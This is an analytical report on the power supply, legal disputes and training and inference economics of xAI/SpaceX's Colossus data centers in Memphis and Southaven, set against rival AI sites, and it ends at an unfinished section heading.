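Turbines can't follow changes this fast. The speed of a turbine's rotor sets the frequency of the current, and a sudden load slows the rotor until more fuel reaches the engine. The public grid spreads a sudden load across hundreds of generators, while Southaven has only a few dozen. When the batteries are off, the swings disturb the generators' frequency and even make the machinery vibrate, according to Measured AI's description of Tesla's field data.

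Batteries can respond within a fraction of a second. They discharge when the chips' demand jumps and recharge when it falls, which keeps the load on the turbines nearly steady. Each of the site's Tesla Megapacks can supply about 2 megawatts and store 3.9 megawatt-hours. A 20-megawatt swing lasting a quarter of a second involves 1.4 kilowatt-hours, so ten Megapacks could cover it with very little of their stored energy. Measured AI reports that Megapacks remove more than 70% of the variation, though much of its evidence comes from Tesla, which Musk also runs.

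SpaceX has installed far more batteries than smoothing requires. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* reports 720 Megapacks in a July satellite image. They would store about 2.8 gigawatt-hours, though Faisal puts the total at 3.3. Either amount could run a 1.5-gigawatt site for about two hours, long enough to start backup generators or get through a short grid emergency.

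This reserve can also speed up a grid connection. Utilities build enough capacity to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year, so a customer that can stop drawing power during those hours requires less new capacity. At Colossus 1, xAI agreed to cut its demand by 50–80% when the grid was under stress, perhaps four or five times a year for two to four hours. The head of the Memphis utility said he would not support the connection without such a commitment. xAI could accept because it had more than 240 Megapacks and its own turbines on the site. Critics point out that a data center may burn more gas during these cuts, so people living nearby don't benefit even though the grid does.

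### The TVA connection

Colossus 2 joined the grid at the end of November 2026. On November 29, Musk posted that the company was connecting the site to TVA at 500 kilovolts, which would bring "almost a gigawatt of additional power" (Voltgrid News, *SpaceX Colossus 2*, 2026). The next day, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the link was in place and that TVA did not expect it to affect Memphis rates.

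A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. A gigawatt at 500 kilovolts needs about a third of the current it would at 161 kilovolts, the voltage of the line that xAI paid to upgrade for Colossus 1. Heat losses rise with the square of the current, so the same wire would lose about a tenth as much power.

How much power TVA has promised is less certain. Voltgrid News found only one approval for Colossus 2's owner, a board vote on August 20 for "more than 100" megawatts. The board did not disclose the terms, so the real figure may be much higher. Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) also gives the new demand as nearly a gigawatt, but that may repeat Musk's own figure. TVA may also have the right to cut the supply at peak hours, as it does at Colossus 1.

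The work took longer than the three months between the vote and the connection. SpaceXAI had to build the lines and transformers itself, and Measured AI had already described a 500-kilovolt substation at the site in June.

If TVA supplies a full gigawatt, it would support about 670 to 830 megawatts of IT power. That is between a little over half and two thirds of what the site would add if it doubles as Musk forecasts. SpaceX could also use the grid power to retire its temporary turbines instead of powering the expansion.

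### What the other sites chose

OpenAI's Stargate program, which includes Abilene, uses both approaches. The table shows the plans for its seven US sites, as recorded in April by Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Power figures are for the whole facility.

| Site | Planned power (GW) | Construction began | Projected completion | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Q2 2024 | Q3 2026 | On-site gas and grid |
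| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2028 | On-site, type unknown |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Q1 2026 | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Q4 2025 | Q4 2028 | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | Q4 2025 | Unknown | Grid |

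About two thirds of the planned capacity is at sites that will generate at least some of their own power. Epoch AI expects this to save time and raise costs, but its completion dates show no clear time saving. The grid-powered Port Washington site started later than the gas-powered site in Shackelford County, Texas, and should finish in the same quarter. However, the Shackelford County site is 50% larger, and its first buildings may be running well before its last.

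Amazon's New Carlisle site relies on the grid and still probably reached a gigawatt slightly before xAI's Colossus 2. Amazon had started a year earlier, and a company that secures a grid connection early enough can avoid much of the delay. On-site gas was most valuable to xAI because it started late.

Meta also chose on-site gas at Prometheus, but its gas plants have lagged behind the tents they are meant to supply. Generating power on site removes the wait for the utility, but the builder then has to get turbines, gas and a permit.

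### What on-site power costs

Small turbines waste much of the energy in their fuel. The permit application for the permanent Southaven plant lists potential emissions of 6.4 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. At the usual emission rate for natural gas, the plant would emit that much by burning fuel that releases about 32 million megawatt-hours of heat. Running nonstop, it would generate 10.9 million megawatt-hours of electricity from that heat, an efficiency of about 34%. Large power stations that also use the exhaust heat to make steam typically exceed 50%, but they take longer to build.

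At that efficiency, and at an illustrative gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Rent, maintenance and spare turbines add to that. The Memphis utility expected to bill Colossus 1 about $7 million a month, which is 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour if the site draws a constant 150 megawatts. On-site power therefore probably costs at least as much as grid power in Memphis, and more when gas is expensive.

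A lab can afford to pay much more for electricity if doing so gets a site running sooner. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site spends about $0.6 billion a year on electricity, while wear and capital costs on its servers and networks come to about $520 million a month. Paying double for electricity for a year would therefore cost about as much as leaving the chips idle for five weeks. If turbines bring a site into service even two months earlier, they are worth the extra expense.

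The time a builder saves depends on which turbines it can get. xAI had rented trailer-mounted turbines running within three months, while Colossus 1 got its first 150 megawatts from the grid after just under a year. The permanent Southaven plant was unfinished six months after it received its permit.

### Pollution, permits and local opposition

xAI's speed in Southaven came partly from running turbines without air permits, and the legality of this is now before a federal court. The civil rights organization NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech on April 14, 2026, according to Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*. They allege that the companies installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without permits or the best available pollution controls.

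The plaintiffs' main concern is nitrogen oxides, a leading cause of smog. Their expert estimates that the 57 temporary turbines present in May could emit 5,300 tons a year, more than any other source in Mississippi, Tennessee or Arkansas, though actual emissions depend on how much the turbines run. The permanent plant could emit about 423 tons a year. Most of the difference comes from catalysts that remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Every turbine in the permanent plant will have one, but only 14 of the 57 temporary turbines did. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* also reports an alleged 47 tons a year of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

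xAI replies that it followed the regulator's advice. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, Judge Debra Brown agreed that the state had told the company its turbines were exempt. But she ruled on October 30 that this did not bind the court, and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under the federal rules Mississippi has adopted. xAI had also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that such suits by private groups are unconstitutional, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) recounts. The judge rejected both arguments. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

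In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI on national security grounds, citing the military's use of xAI's Grok model. On October 19 the judge let the government join the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

Fines alone probably wouldn't stop a project of this size. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate daily violation, the maximum fines would total $1.2 billion a year, about a seventh of the yearly cost of a typical one-gigawatt site. An order to shut turbines down or fit catalysts would do more damage, especially if SpaceX had no other power for the chips. The TVA connection makes the company less vulnerable to such an order.

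Even on the state's own terms, the exemption allowed a turbine that arrived in August 2025 to stay for only twelve months, and the permanent plant was still unfinished when that period ended.

Residents have also complained about noise. xAI and SpaceX are asking a court to dismiss several claims in a proposed class action over the noise, saying the claims rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

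Memphis went through a similar dispute over Colossus 1. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which also represents the NAACP in Mississippi, counted about 35 turbines there in March 2025, most of them without permits. xAI began removing the temporary ones about two months later, when grid power arrived. It kept 15 under a permit that limits the site to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

Some Stargate sites have also met local resistance. According to Epoch AI, Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Michigan project.

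### Whether rivals can copy it

SpaceX's rivals already generate power on site. Crusoe did so at Abilene at about the same time as xAI did in Memphis, and Meta does so in Ohio. The developers Vantage and STACK plan to do so on a larger scale for OpenAI. None of the technology is exclusive to SpaceX, which rents or buys its turbines from suppliers that also serve others.

Turbines appear to be running short. The 57 units at Southaven in May came from several manufacturers, including Caterpillar's Solar Turbines, GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and the Chinese company Jereh, which suggests that xAI took whatever units were available. SpaceX had also committed $925 million to future turbine purchases through 2029. Demand for turbines is still growing. In two weeks around the start of July 2026, developers added 14 gigawatts of power plants, almost all gas-fired, to the Texas connection queue, according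 to Interconnection.fyi, though many may never be built.

Permission is also becoming harder to get. A company that wants to copy what xAI did in Mississippi now faces a federal ruling against the exemption that let xAI start so quickly. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, but lawyers there can cite it. A careful company would get a permit and fit catalysts first, which could use up much of the time that trailers save.

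These shortages favor companies that secured turbines, sites and permits early. SpaceX is one of them, since SemiAnalysis found that Musk already controlled more than 8 gigawatts of power supply. This could keep SpaceX ahead in adding capacity for a year or two, but the advantage should shrink as manufacturers deliver more turbines and utilities finish new lines. An AI lab can also use this power without owning it, as Anthropic does by running Claude on Colossus 2, where it owns no turbines.

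SpaceX is now turning to the grid for larger projects. Voltgrid News reports that the company says it would pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for a planned 6-gigawatt site in Cochise County, Arizona. That is $600 million per gigawatt, less than 2% of Epoch AI's estimate of what a gigawatt site costs to build. Any of the largest cloud companies could also pay that much.

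## What a very large cluster does for training

A hundred megawatts is much easier to find than a gigawatt, so SpaceXAI could have avoided much of its trouble with power by spreading its chips over a dozen smaller sites. The usual reason for putting them in one place is training, which goes fastest when the chips sit close together, because they have to exchange results constantly.

### How chips share one run

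A language model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, in hundreds of thousands of steps. One step goes roughly like this:

1. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and receives its own share of a large batch of text. A copy is too big for one chip, so the chips in a group each hold a part of it and pass intermediate results back and forth many times per step.
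2. Each group predicts its text, measures the errors and calculates how every parameter should change to reduce them.
3. The groups exchange these corrections and average them.
4. Every group applies the average, which makes all the copies identical again, and the next step begins.

The corrections exchanged in the third stage come to 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter. Each chip in Colossus 1 has its own 400-gigabit network link, according to Lockwood's description, and one link would take 40 seconds to carry that much. Engineers therefore divide the corrections among thousands of chips, so that each link carries only a small part.

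No chip can start the next step until the results from all the chips have been averaged. One chip that runs late, called a straggler, holds up all the others. It may be older or sit behind a congested switch, and the more chips a run uses, the more likely it is that at least one will be late. In 2024, experts doubted that xAI could make 100,000 chips work as a single computer, which no company had done before. In autumn of that year, Semafor reported that xAI had done it at Colossus 1.

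### Mixed chips at Colossus 1

xAI later filled Colossus 1 with several generations of Nvidia chips as they became available. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an estimate by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities of about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. If a GB200 and an H100 get the same amount of work, the GB200, which is about 2.5 times as fast, finishes in 40% of the time and sits idle for the other 60%.

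Holding every chip to the pace of an H100 would cut the fleet's performance by 12%, from about 250,000 H100-equivalents to 220,000. The loss is limited because only one chip in eleven was a GB200, and the H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. Engineers can recover some of the loss by giving the faster chips more text per step or a separate job, but they also have to tune the software for each generation, which is harder in a mixed fleet.

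xAI ran into trouble with the network as well. According to Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed insiders, the company had planned to train its best models on Colossus 1 and two other campuses together. Delays on the links between them, aging network equipment and the mix of chips all got in the way, and SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. It had built the two newer sites more uniformly, around Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

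### What the 11% figure measures

A widely repeated figure suggests that xAI lost far more than 12%. Tom's Hardware wrote that xAI was using 11% of its computing power and blamed its mix of chips. Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) interpreted the same 11% as the share of Colossus 1 that Grok needed and blamed weak demand for the chatbot.

Both accounts misread the number. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, which relied on a person who had seen the data in an internal memo, calls it "Model Flops Utilization", or MFU. This is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations:

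MFU = useful operations per second ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip)

A cluster can therefore be busy day and night and still have an MFU of 11% if its chips spend most of their time waiting for data or repeating lost work. The 11% figure also covered xAI's entire fleet of about 500,000 chips, less than half of which were in Colossus 1.

No lab can reach 100% by this measure. A researcher at a competing lab told The Information that most of xAI's rivals struggled to get past 40%, but called xAI's 11% "appallingly low". At those rates, xAI's 500,000 chips would do as much useful training as about 140,000 similar chips at a lab that reached 40%.

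Mixed chips can't be the main cause. On the figures above, they would lower an MFU of 40% to about 35%. The Information points to pauses while researchers study their results, but these lower xAI's figure only if it counted idle chips. Bad software and slow networking more likely explain most of the gap. Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who took over as xAI's president, seems to have seen the gap as an engineering problem. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quotes a memo in which he called the training performance of xAI's compute "embarrassingly low" and promised a large improvement within two months.

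### How long a run takes at Colossus 2

The length of a training run depends on the number of operations it needs, the cluster's peak speed and the MFU. Epoch AI put the peak speed of Colossus 2 in August 2026 at 2.2 × 10²¹ eight-bit operations per second. At an MFU of 40%, the cluster would perform 8.8 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 114,000 seconds, or 1.3 days.

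The table extends this to two of the largest known runs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September 2026. The last column shows 100,000 H100s, the size of Colossus 1 in September 2024.

| Run | Operations | Colossus 2 at 40% MFU | Colossus 2 at 11% MFU | 100,000 H100s at 40% MFU |
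|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run of 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 1.3 days | 4.8 days | 15 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6.6 days | 24 days | 73 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 12 days | 45 days | 137 days |

All three runs fit on a cluster that xAI had two years ago. A site as large as Colossus 2 finishes them faster and leaves time for many more. It could complete 23 runs of 10²⁶ operations in a month. But its lead over Abilene, the next-largest site, matters little for a model that takes months to develop. With both sites at their late-November sizes and the same MFU, a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would take 9 days at Colossus 2 and 13 or 14 at Abilene.

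These times are idealized because they assume the whole site works as one coherent cluster, a set of chips networked tightly enough to share a run. SpaceX built the site in phases and has other customers there. The largest phase has half of the August compute, so a run on that phase alone would take twice as long. Using 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, would double the time again. Breakdowns also slow a run. If each of the site's roughly 440,000 chips failed once in ten years on average, about 120 would fail every day, and any of those failures could send the run back to its last saved copy.

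Another limit is that the steps in a run have to happen in order, so adding chips can speed it up only so far. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 450 billion active parameters would therefore read about 37 trillion tokens in a run of 10²⁶ operations. At 50 million tokens per step, that is 740,000 steps. To finish in 1.3 days, the cluster would have to complete each step in 0.15 seconds, including the exchange of corrections. Larger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond some size each extra token in a batch improves the model less. A lab would probably do better to give such a run a fraction of the site and use the rest for something else.

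Only a much larger run would need the whole site. In 90 days at 40% MFU, Colossus 2 at its August size could perform 6.8 × 10²⁷ operations, seven times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The same run would take 100,000 H100s almost three years. If models of that size turn out to be much better, only labs with giant clusters will be able to train them. So far, the largest known runs have grown slowly. The record less than doubled in the 14 months from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra, whereas the compute of the largest site grows about fourfold in that time at its usual pace. There may be larger runs that aren't publicly known, since Epoch AI has no training compute figure for about half of the notable models, including many of the newest.

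### Reinforcement learning needs less closeness

The steps above belong to pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. Labs then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, many times and an automatic grader scores the attempts. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to good scores.

Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are ordinary inference. One attempt doesn't depend on another, so the chips that produce them don't have to run in sync. Those chips can be in another building or state, and they can be older. A mixed fleet like Colossus 1 suits this work for the same reason it suits serving customers.

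Remote sites don't have to exchange much data with the trainer. They send back finished attempts, which are mostly text, and receive updated model parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte, which a single 400-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 20 seconds. Pretraining groups have to exchange corrections at every step, but a remote site can work for several minutes with a slightly old copy of the model. If the copy gets too old, its attempts no longer show what the current model would do, and the trainer has to correct for this or discard them.

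Reinforcement learning has become a large source of improvement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports figures that Anthropic published for three of its older models, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The three had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison is rough because the tests used different settings, but it suggests that labs can make much better models through reinforcement learning, which depends less on one giant cluster.

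### Training across several sites

Pretraining can be spread over several sites too, if the links between them are good enough. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers in 2023. Each site held complete copies of the model, so the much more frequent exchanges within a copy stayed at one site, and only corrections to the model's weights had to travel between sites. Microsoft has built a dedicated fiber network to connect its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin for joint training.

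Distance adds little delay. Light takes about 6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles through fiber, roughly the distance between the two Fairwater sites, and less than a tenth of a millisecond to travel 10 miles. The delays between xAI's campuses, which Ludlow describes as more than 10 miles apart, therefore probably came from the capacity and age of the equipment. Ten 400-gigabit links would need 4 seconds to carry 2 terabytes of corrections, so a company that wants to send that much at every step has to lay a lot of fiber.

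A lab can also have its sites exchange corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication, though the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Its chips spent 96% of the time computing when they were all in the United States, and 83% when they were on three continents.

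That is a small loss, but the run took only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶. The same methods may lose more at the frontier. Google's experience is better evidence for large models, and it weakens the claim that a lab must own one giant site. A lab with several large sites and good links between them can train on them together, although xAI's failure to join its three campuses shows that this takes skill and the right equipment.

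### Training compute and model quality

The size of a training run does not alone determine how good a model is. Our World in Data attributes the seven largest estimated training runs to OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic is not among them, yet it has some of the strongest models. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the LessWrong forum, uses Epoch AI's capability index to argue that Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI and "become the frontier".

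Anthropic has since confirmed that its runs are small. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also published the company's pretraining loss curve. Co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He was arguing for regulators to cover models above 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, a change he expected to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

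The word "most" allows for important exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more compute, and used 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5.0. If so, the best Claude models may still have needed several times the compute of the others, though Fable would have taken less than GPT-6 Astra or Grok 4. Nesov also halved his earlier estimate of the cluster behind the Claude Opus 4 models, from 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Outside estimates are therefore quite uncertain, and may be too high for other labs as well.

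xAI's experience points the same way. Grok 4 was the largest known run for more than a year, but Musk said in March 2026 that Grok was "currently behind in coding", as Futurism reported. In his April memo Nicolls called the company "clearly behind" its competitors. SpaceXAI released a new flagship in August (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026)). Six weeks later Musk was still promising to join the industry's leaders within six months, according to IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026).

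Grok's lag is good evidence that a record training run doesn't guarantee the best model. It is much weaker evidence against the value of compute in general, because SpaceXAI had only about a third of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025, and its low MFU widened the gap. The company had also lost nine of Musk's 11 co-founders by March, and Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" (Fortune (2026)). Futurism also mentions staff worries about the quality of Grok's training data.

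It is also too early to judge Colossus 2 fully, because it passed 900 megawatts only in June 2026 and a lab needs months to turn new chips into a finished model. If Grok hasn't caught up by Musk's deadline in late March 2027, the case that a giant site gives a lab an advantage in training will be considerably weaker. If it has, the size of the site will be one plausible reason, along with better software and new staff.

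### Research takes most of the compute

People who think compute decides the race can fairly reply that the final training run is a small part of the compute a lab needs. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Less than a third of that was for serving customers, and most of it, and so at least $4.4 billion, went to research and development.

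A final training run costs very little compared with research. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year. At that rate, a 1.3-day run on Colossus 2 at its August size would cost about $29 million. Anthropic spent enough on research in those six months to pay for about 150 such runs. Its costs may be higher because it uses other chips and pays its landlords a profit, but even at three times the price, the money would have covered 50 runs.

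Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A lab can have a very large budget and small final runs because researchers first have to test many changes to the model, the data and the reinforcement learning, and most don't help. McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms, but calls compute an important foundation for the research that produces them.

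Some of these tests have to be large. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small models and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a new model design saves about 10% of training compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A lab with only enough compute for small tests might discard that design, while a lab that could run large tests would keep it and then need less compute than the first lab for its final run.

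This is a strong argument for having a lot of compute, but not for having it all in one place. At 40% MFU, a tenth of Colossus 2 at its August size could finish a test of 10²⁵ operations in 32 hours. Ten research teams could each run one at the same time, but ten separate sites of about 95 megawatts each would produce the same results just as quickly.

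## What agents demand from inference hardware

The rest of a lab's compute goes to serving customers. Agentic workloads use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, cited in the Nvidia article *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). An agent researching a company, for example, adds every query result and every filing it reads to the input for its next step.

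### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole input in parallel. For each token they calculate keys and values, lists of numbers that the model uses to find and draw on information from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. They store these in the KV cache, which sits in HBM, the fast memory attached to each chip.

During decode, the model generates its reply one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chips read the model's parameters and the conversation's entire KV cache from memory, then add the new token's keys and values to the cache. Without the cache, they would have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token.

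Prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware. Prefill reads the parameters once and uses them on thousands of tokens, so its speed is limited by how fast the chips can calculate. Decode reads the same parameters for only one token per user, so it is usually limited by how fast the memory can deliver data. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip specialized for reasoning models, argues that these models' long outputs need much higher memory bandwidth.

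### A model of one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much output a rack can produce. Its main example is the Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 chips linked closely enough to serve one large model together. The rack can perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ four-bit operations per second. It has 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and can read from it at 576 terabytes per second.

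The rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, because much of the model consists of separate parts called experts and each token passes through only a few.

Chips can calculate with one part of the model while they fetch the next, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

time = the larger of compute time and data-movement time

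Compute time depends on the number of operations per token:

operations per token = 2 × active parameters + 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers

For each token, the first term is one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 64 billion operations for Kimi. The second is attention, in which each layer compares the token with all earlier ones several times in parallel, using units called heads. Dividing the total operations for an 8,000-token input by the rack's speed gives a prefill time of about 1 millisecond.

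Data-movement time in decode depends on how much the chips have to read at each step:

data per step = all parameters + users × context length × cache per token

Kimi's parameters take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each, and the rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read them. It has to read nearly all of them at every step because different users' tokens go to different experts. The cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token input, and would be much larger if Kimi didn't compress it. Compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic of attention during decode, but this is worthwhile when memory is the bottleneck.

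### Why batching helps

A rack that served one user at a time would spend nearly all its time reading parameters. Engineers avoid this by batching, or serving many users in the same step, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. They also let the chips prefill new requests while the memory is busy with decode. For *B* users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, the time in milliseconds is then:

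time = the larger of 1.5 × *B* and 869 + 0.5 × *B*

The first expression covers the arithmetic for both stages, and the second covers the reading. Reading the parameters a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, which all users share, and reading each user's own cache adds half a millisecond. The table applies this formula to different numbers of users, without allowing for real-world losses.

| Users at once | Time for 1,000 tokens each (seconds) | Output of the rack (tokens per second) | Speed for each user (tokens per second) |
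|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 667,000 | 133 |

Up to about 870 users, each new user increases total output and barely slows the others. Beyond that, the chips' arithmetic capacity is fully used, so new users slow the others without increasing total output.

Labs probably also use speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each reading of the large model's parameters can produce several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode output for a given number of users, but it doesn't speed up prefill. With this and some finer corrections, the rack's theoretical output is about 610,000 tokens per second.

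Epoch AI then compared its formulas with 111 runs from SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design. The formulas fit best when they assumed 65% of the advertised computing speed, 30% of the advertised memory speed and a delay of 5 milliseconds per step. These values lower the estimate for the rack to about 400,000 tokens per second. The estimate is still an extrapolation, because even the largest run used much less hardware than a full rack.

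Measurements show the same tradeoff between total output and the speed of each request. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results from the industry benchmark MLPerf for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin NVL72. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each request. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second, but only 32 for each request, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. Output depends heavily on the model and the length of the input, so these totals aren't comparable with Epoch AI's 400,000.

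### How long inputs use up the gain

Long inputs make batching less useful, because users share the parameters but not their caches or prefill. With 25,000 tokens of input, the rack runs out of spare arithmetic capacity at about 130 users instead of 870.

When an agent sends 128,000 tokens and receives 1,000, prefill with Kimi takes 64 billion operations per token for the parameters, or about 11 milliseconds of the rack's time in total. Attention work grows much faster with prompt length. At 8,000 tokens, it takes about 0.3 milliseconds of the 1-millisecond prefill. At 128,000, there are 16 times as many tokens, each compared with up to 16 times as many earlier tokens, so attention takes 256 times as long, or about 77 milliseconds.

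Including about 3 milliseconds to write the reply, the request takes 91 milliseconds of arithmetic in theory and 140 at 65% efficiency. At that efficiency, the rack can finish about seven such requests per second, or 7,000 tokens of output per second.

Epoch AI's own result is somewhat higher. It estimates that 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 newer GB300 racks could together produce 500 million tokens per second at this length, or about 10,000 per rack. At 35 tokens per second per agent, the slowest speed Epoch AI considers acceptable, a rack can run about 300 agents at once.

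Such a rack needs about 156 kilowatts, based on the power use of the first cluster at Colossus 2, so a gigawatt of IT power can run about 6,400 of them. The next table uses Epoch AI's totals for three input lengths, each with 1,000 tokens of output.

| Input (tokens) | Output per rack (tokens per second) | Users per rack at 35 tokens per second | Users per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 420,000 | 12,000 | 76 million |
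| 25,000 | 125,000 | 3,600 | 23 million |
| 128,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 1.9 million |

Making the input 16 times as long thus cuts the number of users by a factor of 40. The gap between chat and agents is even larger in practice, because people who chat spend most of their time reading and typing, while an agent usually sends its next request within seconds. A rack can therefore have many times more chat users than it serves at any one moment.

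### What agents actually send

These figures are too pessimistic about agents in one important respect, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, a simplification it acknowledges. Most of what an agent sends at each step is repeated from the previous step, with a little text added at the end. If the server has kept the KV cache, it has to prefill only the added text.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark based on SemiAnalysis's own use of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The benchmark draws on more than 8,000 recorded sessions, which contained 3.4 million requests and cost over $3 million. The public version uses 393 of these sessions.

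The benchmark keeps a fixed number of these sessions running at once. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, it replaces the original text with synthetic text but preserves the length of each request, the pauses between requests, the sub-agents and the parts that requests share. It also puts a unique marker at the start of each replayed conversation so that a server can't reuse the cache from an earlier replay and look faster than it is.

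In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. One request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input. In the recordings themselves, the median input was higher, at 142,000 tokens. The data comes from a research firm whose staff use agents heavily, so other companies' agents may send less. Quilici and colleagues also found that servers could take more than 95% of the input from the cache.

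With 95% reuse, an 88,000-token request needs new prefill for only about 4,400 tokens. These account for about 10% of the attention work, rather than 5%, because they come at the end and attend to everything before them. In the 128,000-token example, total arithmetic time falls from 91 to about 11 milliseconds, so the chips could calculate fast enough for about 2,400 agents per rack instead of 300.

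### Memory, storage and routing

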